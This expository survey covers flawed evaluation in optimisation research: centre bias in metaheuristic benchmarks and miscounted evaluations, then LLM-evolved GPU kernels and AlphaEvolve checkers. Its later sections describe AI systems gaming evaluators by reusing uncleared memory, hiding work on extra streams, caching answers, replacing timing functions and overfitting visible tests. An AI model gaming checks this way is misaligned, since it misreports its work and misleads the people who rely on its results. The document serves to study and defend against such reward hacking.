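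Teaching–learning-based optimisation (TLBO) fails this condition about half the time. Rao and Patel (2012), two of its developers, describe it as an imitation of a classroom. The best candidate is the teacher, T, and each learner x moves to

x + r(T − kM),

where M is the average of the class, r is a random number between 0 and 1, and k is either 1 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose the whole class has gathered near a point c. If k is 1, the bracket is zero and the learner stays put. If k is 2, the learner moves to (1 − r)c, which lies between c and zero. TLBO keeps a move only if it improves the result. When the best point is at zero, these moves keep succeeding on the sum of squares, but when it is elsewhere, many of them fail.

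### Kůdela's test for centre bias

Jakub Kůdela described the problem in his 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*. According to Brno University of Technology, where he works, he knew of two earlier cases in which someone had questioned a particular publication, but concluded that the error was systemic. By then he had described seven methods with the error.

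He soon extended the work to 90 methods. Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested each one as follows:

1. Run the method 20 times on each of 13 standard functions with 30 variables, allowing at most 50,000 evaluations per run.
2. For each function, average the error, which is the gap between the best value found and the true minimum. Treat any error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸.
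3. Move each function by 10 percent of its range in every coordinate and repeat the runs.
4. Divide the error on the moved function by the error on the original.
5. Take the geometric mean of the 13 ratios. If it is above 10, the method has a centre bias.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios for the 13 functions (the thirteenth root of their product), which keeps one extreme ratio from determining the score. A method without the bias should score close to 1. The satin bowerbird optimiser had a ratio of about 49,500 on one function but an overall score of 3.95. One of the 13 functions, Schwefel 2.26, has its best point far from the centre and serves as a control.

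The table compares two of the methods on five of the functions. L-SHADE is an established variant of differential evolution, and the Runge Kutta optimiser appeared in 2021.

| Function | L-SHADE, original | L-SHADE, moved | Runge Kutta, original | Runge Kutta, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000013 |
| Rastrigin | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10⁻⁸ | 29.9 |
| Ackley | 0.00000024 | 0.00000026 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.86 |
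| Griewank | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0125 |
| Schwefel 2.26 (control) | 164 | 180 | 4,190 | 4,900 |

On the 13 original functions, the Runge Kutta optimiser had a smaller error than L-SHADE on six, the same error on four and a larger one on three. After the move, L-SHADE did better on all 13. A paper that used only the original functions could have presented the newer method as the better one.

Small differences can look large when expressed as a ratio. On the sum of squares function, the Runge Kutta optimiser's error grew 130-fold but was negligible for most purposes both before and after. But on the Rastrigin function, its result went from perfect to poor.

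*Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (2026) describes another test, which runs an algorithm many times on a function that returns random numbers. Because the values are random, any pattern in where the runs end must come from the algorithm. Xu and colleagues applied this test and Kůdela's to 310 optimisers written by language models. The random-function test flagged 290 of them, mostly for clustering points at the edges of the range, and only 19 showed a concentration in the middle. The test can find biases that make little difference to results on ordinary functions, so Xu and colleagues relied on Kůdela's test to identify centre bias.

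### How many methods have the bias

Kůdela's test flagged 47 of the 90 methods, which were published between 1987 and 2022. By his dates, it flagged none of the 23 methods from before 2012, 13 of the 28 from 2012 to 2018, and 34 of the 39 from 2019 to 2022. The threshold makes little difference. A threshold of 5 would have flagged 49 methods, and one of 100 would have flagged 41.

The earliest flagged method is TLBO, which Kůdela dates to 2012, although a journal had already received a critique of it in October 2011. The bias probably goes back further. *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research* (LaTorre, Molina and colleagues, 2020) says that many versions of genetic algorithms, particle swarms and differential evolution have exploited central optima. The basic versions of all three passed Kůdela's test, so this remark must concern other variants or weaker effects.

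Kůdela took the 90 methods from mealpy, a Python library, and from code shared on the MathWorks website, including only the original version of each. They are not a random sample, so the rate of 52 percent cannot be applied to all published metaheuristics. The rate elsewhere could be higher, since Kůdela suspects that including the many "improved" versions would raise it. It could also be lower, if methods with very good results on centred functions became popular and were therefore more likely to enter a library. The flagged methods are also not independent, because one group of researchers was involved in 20 of the 47.

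Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a larger collection of methods, using functions of five and ten variables. They used all 231 usable methods in mealpy, including many variants, and drew 99 at random from 260 in another library. The test flagged 149 of the 325 methods that gave a valid result with five variables (45.8 percent) and 154 of the 324 that did so with ten (47.5 percent). Kůdela had also tested methods from mealpy, so the two results are only partly independent, but the rate among the methods drawn from the other library was similar, at 41.8 percent with both five and ten variables.

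Under the same test, fewer than 2 percent of the published optimisers written by language models had the bias. Most of the optimisers written by language models had been selected by a search on benchmarks whose best points usually lie away from the centre, so the difference reflects the benchmarks more than who wrote the code.

### How the bias survives and what it is worth

An inventor can benefit from the bias without knowing about it. Trying several update rules and keeping the one with the best results is a search that uses the benchmark as its fitness function. Xu and colleagues tested this idea with LLaMEA, which uses a language model to write optimisers and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They ran it 20 times on functions with the best point at or near the centre, and 20 times on the same functions shifted by a new random amount in every run.

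With ten variables, Kůdela's test flagged five of the 20 final optimisers from the centred group and none from the other. Biased code reached the top of the population in six runs of the centred group and stayed there to the end in five. It also reached the top in three runs of the other group, but better code replaced it each time. These numbers are small, the difference between the final optimisers is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.094), and the researchers enlarged both groups after seeing early results, so they call the evidence exploratory.

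They also found the lines of code responsible, some of which looked harmless. One particle swarm optimiser searched between −5 and 5 and limited each particle's speed to 5, so a particle at the edge of the range that moved inwards at full speed landed exactly on zero. Changing the limit to 4.7 reduced the optimiser's bias score from 986 to 1.7. Its average performance on centred functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.738 to 0.416. On moved functions, where landing on zero had not helped, it barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.394.

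Starting a search at the centre can be reasonable. If the best point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, its expected squared distance from the centre is half that from a random starting point. One of the flagged optimisers began its search at the centre, and when Xu and colleagues made it start at a random point, its performance on functions whose best point had been moved fell from 0.496 to 0.231. They conclude that a feature should be judged by whether it still helps after the best point has moved.

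Kůdela is harsher and writes that the biased methods "cannot be considered as efficient algorithms", but his own results support a milder verdict for at least one of them. The Runge Kutta optimiser had smaller errors than basic differential evolution on 11 of the 13 moved functions, although it did worse than L-SHADE on all 13. A biased method's results on centred functions overstate its ability, but its performance on other functions has to be measured separately.

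### Shifted and rotated functions

The obvious correction is to move the best point away from the centre. LaTorre and colleagues note that the main benchmarks for this kind of problem have done this since 2005. Benchmarks that could expose the bias therefore existed about seven years before the first method that Kůdela flagged, but researchers could still choose the older functions.

Newer benchmarks also rotate the functions. They replace f(x) by f(M(x − o)), where o moves the best point and the matrix M turns the coordinate axes. Rotation deals with a different weakness. The function x² + 100y² is easy to minimise one variable at a time, because the best value of x is 0 whatever y is. Turned by 45 degrees, it becomes

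50.5x² + 50.5y² − 99xy.

If y is 10, the best value of x is now about 9.8, and if x is 9.8, the best value of y is about 9.6. A method that adjusts one variable at a time gets only 2 percent closer to the optimum with each adjustment.

Novák, Bezděk and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010–2024)* that the widespread use of rotated test functions from 2014 helped variants of differential evolution to dominate these annual contests. They argue that rotation held back genetic algorithms and particle swarms, which often search along the coordinate axes. This is an interpretation of the rankings, and other things also changed over those years.

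Rotating a function around the centre leaves its best point at the centre, so rotation alone cannot expose a centre bias. In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark*, Sroka and Wierzchoń (2026) switched moving and rotation on and off separately for 29 functions. They tested a hybrid of the marine predators algorithm, the original version of which had been flagged by Kůdela's test with a score of 106. Moving the functions generally made the results worse, while rotation alone caused no systematic loss. The experiment covers only this hybrid, but it supports the 2021 contest organisers' decision to leave some of the unmoved versions out of the ranking because those versions could favour methods drawn to zero.

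The choice of test functions can reverse a ranking. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026) compared methods that architects might use when they can run only about a thousand evaluations. Harris hawks optimisation would have been the first choice on centred functions with 30 variables, but it came last when the same functions were moved and rotated. Ambrosini was also testing new methods of his own, one of which ranked first on the moved and rotated functions, so an independent repetition would be useful. The drop for Harris hawks optimisation is more credible because Kůdela had already given it a bias score of 162,000.

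Algorithms can also be tuned to a benchmark with one fixed, published shift. Drawing a new random shift for every run, as Xu and colleagues did, makes this harder, but the functions are still artificial. In *Benchmarking for Metaheuristic Black-Box Optimization*, Sala and Müller (2020) point out that nobody has a reliable way to relate performance on many of these functions to performance on industrial problems. They favour choosing a well-defined class of problems, developing a method on some of them and testing it on others.

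### Miscounted function evaluations

A comparison is also unfair if one method gets more evaluations than another, which can happen in language-model search too. Many studies of metaheuristics gave each method the same number of iterations, but some methods use more evaluations per iteration than others.

Suppose each method has a population of 50 and runs for 600 iterations. A method that evaluates each member once per iteration makes 30,000 evaluations. TLBO evaluates each member twice per iteration, once after it moves relative to the teacher and once after it learns from another member, so it makes 60,000. An independent implementation, MathWorks' *Teaching Learning Based Optimization*, gives the exact total as 2NI + N for N members and I iterations, where the last N counts the initial population.

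Doubling the number of evaluations can greatly reduce the reported error. If a method's error falls tenfold every 5,000 evaluations, it reaches a millionth of its starting value after 30,000 evaluations and a trillionth after 60,000.

Črepinšek, Liu and Mernik (2012), in *A note on teaching–learning-based optimization algorithm*, examined TLBO's code and repeated its experiments. They reported that the published description omitted at least one important step, that its formulae for the number of evaluations were wrong, and that its developers had wrongly said it had no parameters to set. They also found that some comparisons had used different stopping rules for different methods. Under roughly equal conditions, TLBO no longer outperformed the other methods.

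Its developers disputed this. Rao and Patel replied that they had already dealt with all the criticisms in an earlier paper, and that TLBO needs no settings beyond the population size and number of generations that every such method needs. They gave the number of evaluations as twice the population size times the number of generations, plus those needed to replace duplicate candidates. Waghmare (2013), in *Comments on "A note on teaching–learning-based optimization algorithm"*, objected that the critics had relied on only two early papers. He re-examined the critics' experiments and concluded that, with properly tuned common settings, TLBO performs well even on problems where a candidate's score is a poor guide to its distance from the best point.

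The critics answered in *Is a comparison of results meaningful from the inexact replications of computational experiments?* (2016), which estimates how much error incorrect counting can cause. They advise researchers to repeat experiments exactly where possible and otherwise to report a margin of error.

By the end of 2012 both sides accepted that TLBO makes about two evaluations per member in each iteration. They still disagreed about whether the early comparisons had been fair and how well the method performs. Counting evaluations correctly does not settle how well it performs if the test functions have their best point at the centre of the search range. In Rao and Patel's own comparison, with a limit of 30,000 evaluations, TLBO reached exactly zero on the sum of squares and Griewank functions, whose best points are at zero. On Schwefel, where the best point is far from the centre, its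 average error was 294, against 4 for a modified bee-colony method. This result is consistent with a bias towards the centre but does not establish one, because several particle swarms did even worse than TLBO on Schwefel.

The number of evaluations per cycle can vary during a run of the artificial bee colony algorithm, introduced in 2005, so a formula may not be enough to convert cycles into evaluations. In the algorithm's standard form with 20 food sources, "employed bees" make 20 evaluations per cycle and "onlookers" make another 20. A "scout" makes one more only if some source has failed to improve for long enough. In *On clarifying misconceptions when comparing variants of the Artificial Bee Colony Algorithm*, Mernik, Liu and colleagues (2015) warned against comparing such methods by iterations and published a new implementation. Dervis Karaboga, who devised the original algorithm, was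 a co-author.

### Common counters and shared code

The most dependable remedy is to count function calls outside the algorithm. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a method could call the function only through a wrapper, a short piece of code that counted every call and stopped the run at the limit. The wrapper also recorded the best point within the permitted range, so a method could not report a better result than it had found.

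Ambrosini used a similar arrangement, with a limit of 1,200 evaluations that included any extra ones a method used to refine its best solution. In one of his new methods, the refinement did not help enough on functions with 30 variables to justify the evaluations it used. If he had not counted those evaluations, the refinement could have seemed to improve the method without using any extra ones.

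A comparison can be unfair even when both algorithms make the same number of evaluations. Liao, Aydin and Stützle (2013) observed that researchers had often tested bee-colony variants under different conditions and put different amounts of effort into tuning them. A new method that its inventor has tuned for weeks may beat an old one left at its default settings, even if both make 30,000 evaluations.

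Shared code lets other researchers check such details and avoids disputes over what a published description means. A second exchange about TLBO concerned a version for problems with several objectives. Chinta and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had run into obstacles implementing it, and Rai (2017) replied in a published comment that they had misunderstood the algorithm.

Libraries can also mislead, because their version of an algorithm may differ from the original. Xu and colleagues ran two libraries' versions of the grey wolf optimiser on the same shifted sum-of-squares function in five variables. One reached an error of about 0.001 and the other about 6,500.

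## GPU code evolved by language models: false speedups from 2025

Random edits break most programs, so older searches spent much of their time on candidates that could not run. A language model can read a working program and write a new version with a fair chance of running. Systems such as AlphaEvolve use language models this way to search for many kinds of programs.

Since early 2025, several groups have applied the method to kernels for graphics processors (GPUs), which do the heavy calculation in AI systems. The evaluator only has to check that a new kernel's output matches that of an existing program and that it runs faster. Both checks turned out to be easy to get wrong, even though the task seems well suited to automatic scoring.

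### KernelBench and an early warning

Most of this work has used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each gives some neural-network code written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and asks for a faster replacement. Level 1 tasks are single operations such as multiplying two matrices, level 2 tasks are short sequences of operations, and level 3 tasks are whole networks. The evaluator runs both versions on the same random input, accepts the replacement if its output is within 0.01 of the original's, and computes

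speedup = (running time of the PyTorch code) / (running time of the replacement).

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, removed 45 of these 250 tasks because of weaknesses it described in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (14 February 2025). Some had outputs so close to zero that errors fell within the tolerance. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. In a list of 10,000 numbers the shares average 0.0001, so a kernel that returns only zeros can be within 0.01 of every right answer. Other tasks gave almost the same output for any input, so a kernel could pass by returning a stored answer.

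METR also discarded 17 solutions whose running time it could not measure reliably, and one that was implausibly fast. It believed this kernel had received memory that still held the correct answer. On the tasks it kept or added, METR's own search achieved an average speedup of about 2x when it took the best result from any model, and its highest speedup on any task was 30x.

### Sakana AI's announcement of February 2025

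Six days later Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch.

In the system described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models first translate the PyTorch code into a working kernel, which starts an evolutionary search. In each round, the system shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for new ones. It tests four proposals at a time and records the results. Some prompts ask the models to combine several good kernels, as crossover does in older systems. For later tasks, the system can also retrieve fast kernels from related tasks as examples, so an exploit could spread from one task to another.

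The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34, much smaller than the headline figure, and 186 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch. But Lange and colleagues reported speedups of 50 or more for a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

Outsiders could test the kernels because Sakana AI had released them. Twitter user @main_horse helped test them and identify a flaw in the evaluator's handling of memory, which had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. On 24 February, Halfacree (2025) updated *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* with a statement from the company, which acknowledged the memory exploit and said the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. Sakana AI had strengthened the evaluator and promised a revised paper. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

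The company had known that such exploits were possible. According to Halfacree, it had discarded some early results in which the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also cite METR's work but kept the unfiltered tasks so that their results could be compared with KernelBench's. They checked their best kernels for accuracy and obvious tricks, but these checks were not enough.

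The amended report describes the affected kernels as "a small percentage of cases" and the statement describes them as "a number of cases", but neither gives a count. The report's summary still gives the figures of 186 tasks and 50-fold speedups. Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, offered a rough correction to Nikkei Asia. He expects the gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's summary of the interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

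### A kernel that computes nothing

A kernel can pass without doing any work. Suppose the task is to double every number in a list, and the input is 1, 2, 3.

1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch code, which writes 2, 4, 6 into a block of the graphics processor's memory.
2. The evaluator copies this answer elsewhere for the comparison and releases the block. The numbers stay in the block until something overwrites them.
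3. The candidate asks for space for three numbers and does not ask for it to be cleared. The memory manager hands over the block it has just got back, because it is the right size.
4. The candidate returns the block without calculating anything.
5. The evaluator compares 2, 4, 6 with 2, 4, 6 and records a pass.

If the PyTorch code takes 1 millisecond and the empty kernel takes 0.01 milliseconds, the evaluator reports a speedup of 100. A kernel can also calculate half the output and leave the old answer in the other half. This is harder to spot because the kernel does some of the computation.

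The evaluator can expose the fault by running the candidate first, running it in a separate process, or filling the released block with a wrong value such as −999. Filling it with not-a-number could let the kernel pass, as in Feldt's brake simulator. New random inputs would not help, because the evaluator would run the PyTorch code on each one first and leave the new right answer in memory. Forbidding uncleared memory would be a poor remedy because clearing wastes time if a kernel is about to write to every position.

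### Sakana AI's second paper

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the company's revised work in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the evolutionary system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

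They list 88 contaminated tasks, or 44 percent. Their tests of the outputs resembled METR's, but they also asked a language model to find tasks whose PyTorch code was needlessly slow. For 62 of the 88 tasks, slow PyTorch code is the only fault listed. On these tasks, even a correct kernel can show a misleading speedup, as two examples in the paper show.

One kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one and was 51 times as fast as the PyTorch code. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so the product only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number. The PyTorch code multiplied the matrices in full, including the zeros. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, full multiplication takes about 8,000 times as many arithmetic operations as the kernel's shortcut. The shortcut is legitimate, but a programmer could have got most of the gain by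 rewriting the PyTorch code.

The kernel also relied on the size of the test matrix. It processes blocks of 128 columns and writes a zero even for positions beyond the end of a row. With 4,096 columns, the blocks fit exactly, so none extends past the end of a row. With 100 columns, 28 of those zeros would land at the start of the next row and could overwrite correct values.

The other kernel appeared to be 124 times as fast. Its task ended by applying softmax to lists that contained a single number. Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the result for a single number is always 1. The kernel output 1 directly and skipped the task's earlier calculations. Its output was correct, but the speedup came from a mistake in the task.

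Kernels like these can dominate an average. If the 3.13 is an ordinary mean, the second kernel alone added about 0.6 to it, and the 88 excluded tasks averaged about 5.2. The average therefore fell to 1.49 because tasks were left out, many of which had correct kernels, so the drop is weak evidence of how many kernels used the memory exploit. The remaining tasks still tested each kernel on only one input size.

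Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, to address this. A kernel's output must match PyTorch's across several input sizes, random seeds and ways of setting the network's initial values, with a tolerance of 0.00001 instead of 0.01. The evaluator times each kernel over 2,000 runs after 25 warm-up runs, and the researchers compared several timing methods. Some tasks also cover the backward pass, the calculation a network needs for training.

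The evolved kernels reached speedups of up to about 2.5 times on most forward tasks and smaller gains on backward ones. On input sizes not used in the search, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, but a kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. The choice of baseline mattered even more. One kernel was 12.5 times as fast as the PyTorch code when that code was run in one of two standard ways, but 0.18 times as fast when it was run in the other.

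The new system also has three language-model verifiers read each kernel before it runs, looking for code that will not compile, code that misuses memory and code that gives wrong numbers. Their accuracy was 82, 80 and 73 percent on balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would get 50 percent. A score of 73 percent on 30 kernels is compatible with a true accuracy of about 54 to 88 percent. The researchers had tuned the verifiers' instructions on these sets, which tends to inflate the scores, but they report similar performance on about 20 new kernels.

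The verifiers are wrong a quarter of the time, which is too often for a final check, but they only select which four of eight proposals to run. The ordinary tests still determine whether a kernel is accepted as correct. With the verifiers, the share of valid kernels among those tested on forward tasks rose from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. This mainly saves computing time, since an incorrect kernel that can pass the ordinary tests will still pass them if the verifiers let it through.

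### Faults in timing

A correct kernel can show a false speedup if the timer misses some of its work. Graphics processors take work from queues called streams, and KernelBench's timer recorded when work started and finished only on the main stream. A kernel that put its work on a second stream could appear to finish almost immediately.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports how often this happened in one system. The system used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, instead of evolutionary search, but its evaluator had the same role. In an early version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8 percent) avoided the timer by running work on extra streams, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The fix made the main stream wait for all the others before the timer stopped. GenProg's programs had similarly escaped a limit on processor time by sleeping.

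Repeated timing can also produce false speedups. An evaluator usually averages many timed runs of a kernel because a single run is noisy. If every run uses the same input, the kernel can store its first answer and return it on later runs. If the calculation takes 1 millisecond and looking up the stored answer takes 0.001, the average over 100 runs is about 0.011 milliseconds, an apparent speedup of 91 times. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times from an evaluator that reused its inputs. The researchers responded by adding rules against such shortcuts to every agent's instructions.

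Very short tasks distort the score even without an exploit, because starting a kernel takes a few thousandths of a millisecond. If starting takes 0.005 milliseconds and the calculation takes 0.008, doubling the speed of the calculation gives an overall speedup of only 1.44. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged dozens of tasks for this reason, raising the running time of one simple operation from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. It also repaired tasks whose output never changed, including those with the pattern that had produced the 124-fold speedup.

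The baseline can be unfairly slow as well. Recent Nvidia processors can multiply matrices up to eight times as fast if they round the numbers to a shorter format called TF32, which is accurate enough for most neural networks. PyTorch users can switch this on with one setting, but earlier evaluations left it off. A kernel that used TF32 could therefore look much faster than PyTorch even if it was no faster than PyTorch with that setting on. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) switches TF32 on for the baseline and adds hidden tests with other kinds of input. According to Turing, an AI company, the best model's average speedup then fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

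Timing errors can also hide a real gain. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes re-testing every apparent speedup in a separate process. In one case, the researchers' hand-written timing loop paused between runs. The processor slowed its clock during these pauses, which made the kernel look slow, so the researchers withdrew a correct result.

### Comparing a kernel with the hardware's limits

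Patching faults one at a time leaves open those nobody has thought of. Stanford Scaling Intelligence therefore recommends calculating the shortest time in which the processor could do the task and distrusting any kernel that runs faster. This check does not depend on knowing the exploit.

One example is multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an Nvidia H100. Each number in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. The processor can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format used, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Reading the two matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The processor can calculate and move data at the same time, so the minimum is the longer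 of the two times, 0.14 milliseconds, and a kernel that finishes in 0.05 milliseconds has not done the full calculation.

This check resembles the energy calculation for Feldt's aircraft and would catch an empty kernel on any large task. It would miss an exploit that stays within the limit, such as a kernel that does half the work and finishes in 0.2 milliseconds.

The limit must also hold for every way of solving the problem. If one of the two matrices is diagonal, a kernel can read the other and write the result in about 0.02 milliseconds. A researcher who applied the limit for ordinary multiplication would wrongly reject this kernel.

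Stanford Scaling Intelligence still advises people to read the code of any high-scoring kernel, because patching known exploits has led to new ones that were often harder to detect. Its list of exploits includes two that people would not find by timing a program or comparing its speed with the hardware's limit. Some programs call PyTorch's existing routines when the task is to write a new kernel, and others contain a new kernel but never run it.

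*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits, counts exploits by type. Automatic checks and a language-model reader rejected 589 of an AI agent's submissions, or 14.5 percent. The largest group, 259 kernels, calculated at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 replaced the timing functions with ones that reported shorter times, 100 hid work on other streams, and 67 returned stored answers. These counts exclude any exploits that went undetected. Using lower precision is less clearly cheating than falsifying the timing, since *KernelBench-Verified* handles it by letting PyTorch use lower precision too.

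Large gains are still possible under such checks. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports an average speedup of 5.54× over the official baseline on 26 of the benchmark's kernels. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report taking a first, a second and a third place in a contest with 245 submissions, using kernels written entirely by AI agents.

### Gains that disappear outside the visible test

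*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports that 73.8 percent of optimisations on KernelBench, and 46.8 percent on ALE-Bench, improved the score the agent could see without improving a held-out one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues reprint this earlier study of theirs in full in *SpecBench* (2026).

At each of 100 steps, an agent's language model proposed changes to a program and ran the visible test, and a tree search chose which version to develop further. Like evolutionary search, this method uses variation and selection, but it lacks the usual population and crossover. Zhao and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on 43 KernelBench tasks and ten ALE-Bench problems, which involve scheduling, packing and similar puzzles. They ran each model on each task or problem three times in each of five configurations.

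For KernelBench, the visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself. For the held-out test, the researchers put the kernel into a complete neural network and measured how fast the network trained. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it made the kernel faster by itself but training failed or was no faster.

This definition covers much more than evaluation bugs. If a legitimate kernel is 1.5 times as fast as the original, but the operation takes up only 2 percent of training time, training becomes just 0.7 percent faster. With random measurement errors of about 1 percent, roughly a quarter of such kernels will show no gain and count as hacking. A kernel that works correctly but cannot be used in training also counts. On ALE-Bench, the visible score came from a few test cases and the held-out score from the full set, and the researchers describe the failures as overfitting.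 The study does not report how many of the 73.8 percent were exploits, so the figure is not comparable to the 32.8 percent in *CUDA-L1*.

The visible score was a poor guide to real gains, and it became a worse one as the search went on. The gap between the share of KernelBench tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100.

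They also tried self-critique, in which the model reviewed the changes and scores so far and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, they added its warning to later prompts but left the score and the selection rule unchanged. In three configurations, a critique followed each step with a fixed probability, and in another it followed every improvement in the visible score. The table gives the percentage of optimisations that counted as reward hacking.

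| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10 percent of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15 percent of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20 percent of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After every improvement | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing every improvement gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. There is also no obvious reason why about 15 reviews in a run should help when 10 or 20 do not. These results may be due to chance differences between runs, and they give little reason to rely on self-critique. A model can detect a crude exploit by reading the code, but the visible cases may not show that a packing method will do badly on others.

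The main part of *SpecBench* answers one objection to the earlier definition, because its held-out tests add no new requirements and only combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. Across 30 programming tasks, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed when features had to work together. In one case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the visible tests' inputs instead of a compiler.

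Changing the agent may help where self-critique did not. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrites an agent's own program and keeps the versions that earn the best grades. On KernelBench tasks not used in the selection, the original agent exploited the evaluation 55 percent of the time, two later versions did so 39 and 32 percent of the time, and an agent designed by people did so 39 percent of the time. The grades did not measure this behaviour, and the experiment does not identify which rewrites reduced it.

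## Errors in the checkers behind AlphaEvolve and similar systems

A program can check many mathematical results without measuring anything, whereas an evaluator for GPU code has to measure time, which depends on the state of the machine. For example, a short program can check a packing of circles in a square by comparing distances. Such programs can still accept a wrong result, because computers round most numbers and because many mathematical conditions apply at infinitely many points, of which a program can test only some. Evolutionary searches have exploited both weaknesses.

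### How AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects

Google DeepMind (2025) presented uses in mathematics and GPU programming when it announced AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. For each problem, the user supplies a description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. A language model rewrites the better programs in each generation to produce the next.

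The evolved program usually searches for a mathematical object rather than describing one directly. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, starting from the best object found so far. The program's score is the score of the best object it returns. One call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of objects.

Scoring many programs gives even a rare flaw in the evaluator far more chances to appear. Once the evaluator accepts an invalid object as the best so far, every later program starts from it.

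AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Many of these results are bounds, and a construction proves a bound only if it meets the problem's conditions exactly. For example, the kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593. An arrangement of 593 spheres with tiny overlaps would not have proved the new bound, because it might be impossible to remove all the overlaps.

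In mathematics, unlike in most of the earlier cases, a researcher can check the object without understanding the program that found it. Researchers can use a quick, approximate evaluator to guide the search and a slow, strict one to check the final object.

### Conditions tested only at sample points

The team's first problem was to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself is large relative to the square of its total area, for every shift from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The evaluator estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score.

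For example, the area under sin²(1000πx) between x = 0 and x = 1 is 1/2, but a program that samples the function at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on gets zero every time and estimates the area as zero. If the score is calculated by dividing by this estimate, it can grow without limit.

Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant on each of a fixed set of equal intervals. The area under a step function is a finite sum. Its overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between shifts by whole multiples of the interval width, so the smallest overlap must occur at one of those shifts, and a program can test them all. Step functions gave the team valid improvements on related problems, including one where AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

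The same weakness affects conditions such as "this function is never negative". The function 0.1 − sin²(1000πx) equals 0.1 at every sample point in the example above but falls to −0.9 halfway between them. An evaluator can rule this out if it has an upper limit, L, on how steep the function can be. If the samples are h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest sample, so an evaluator that requires every sample to be at least Lh/2 accepts only functions that are never negative. Here L is about 3,142 and h is 0.001, so each sample would have to be at least 1.57, and the evaluator would reject the function.

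The same difficulty arises in the moving sofa problem, but in time rather than space. The problem is to find the largest flat shape that can pass round a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and cut away every part that would leave the corridor as the shape moved along the path. If the evaluator had checked only the listed positions, it could have accepted a shape that passed through a wall while moving from one position to the next.

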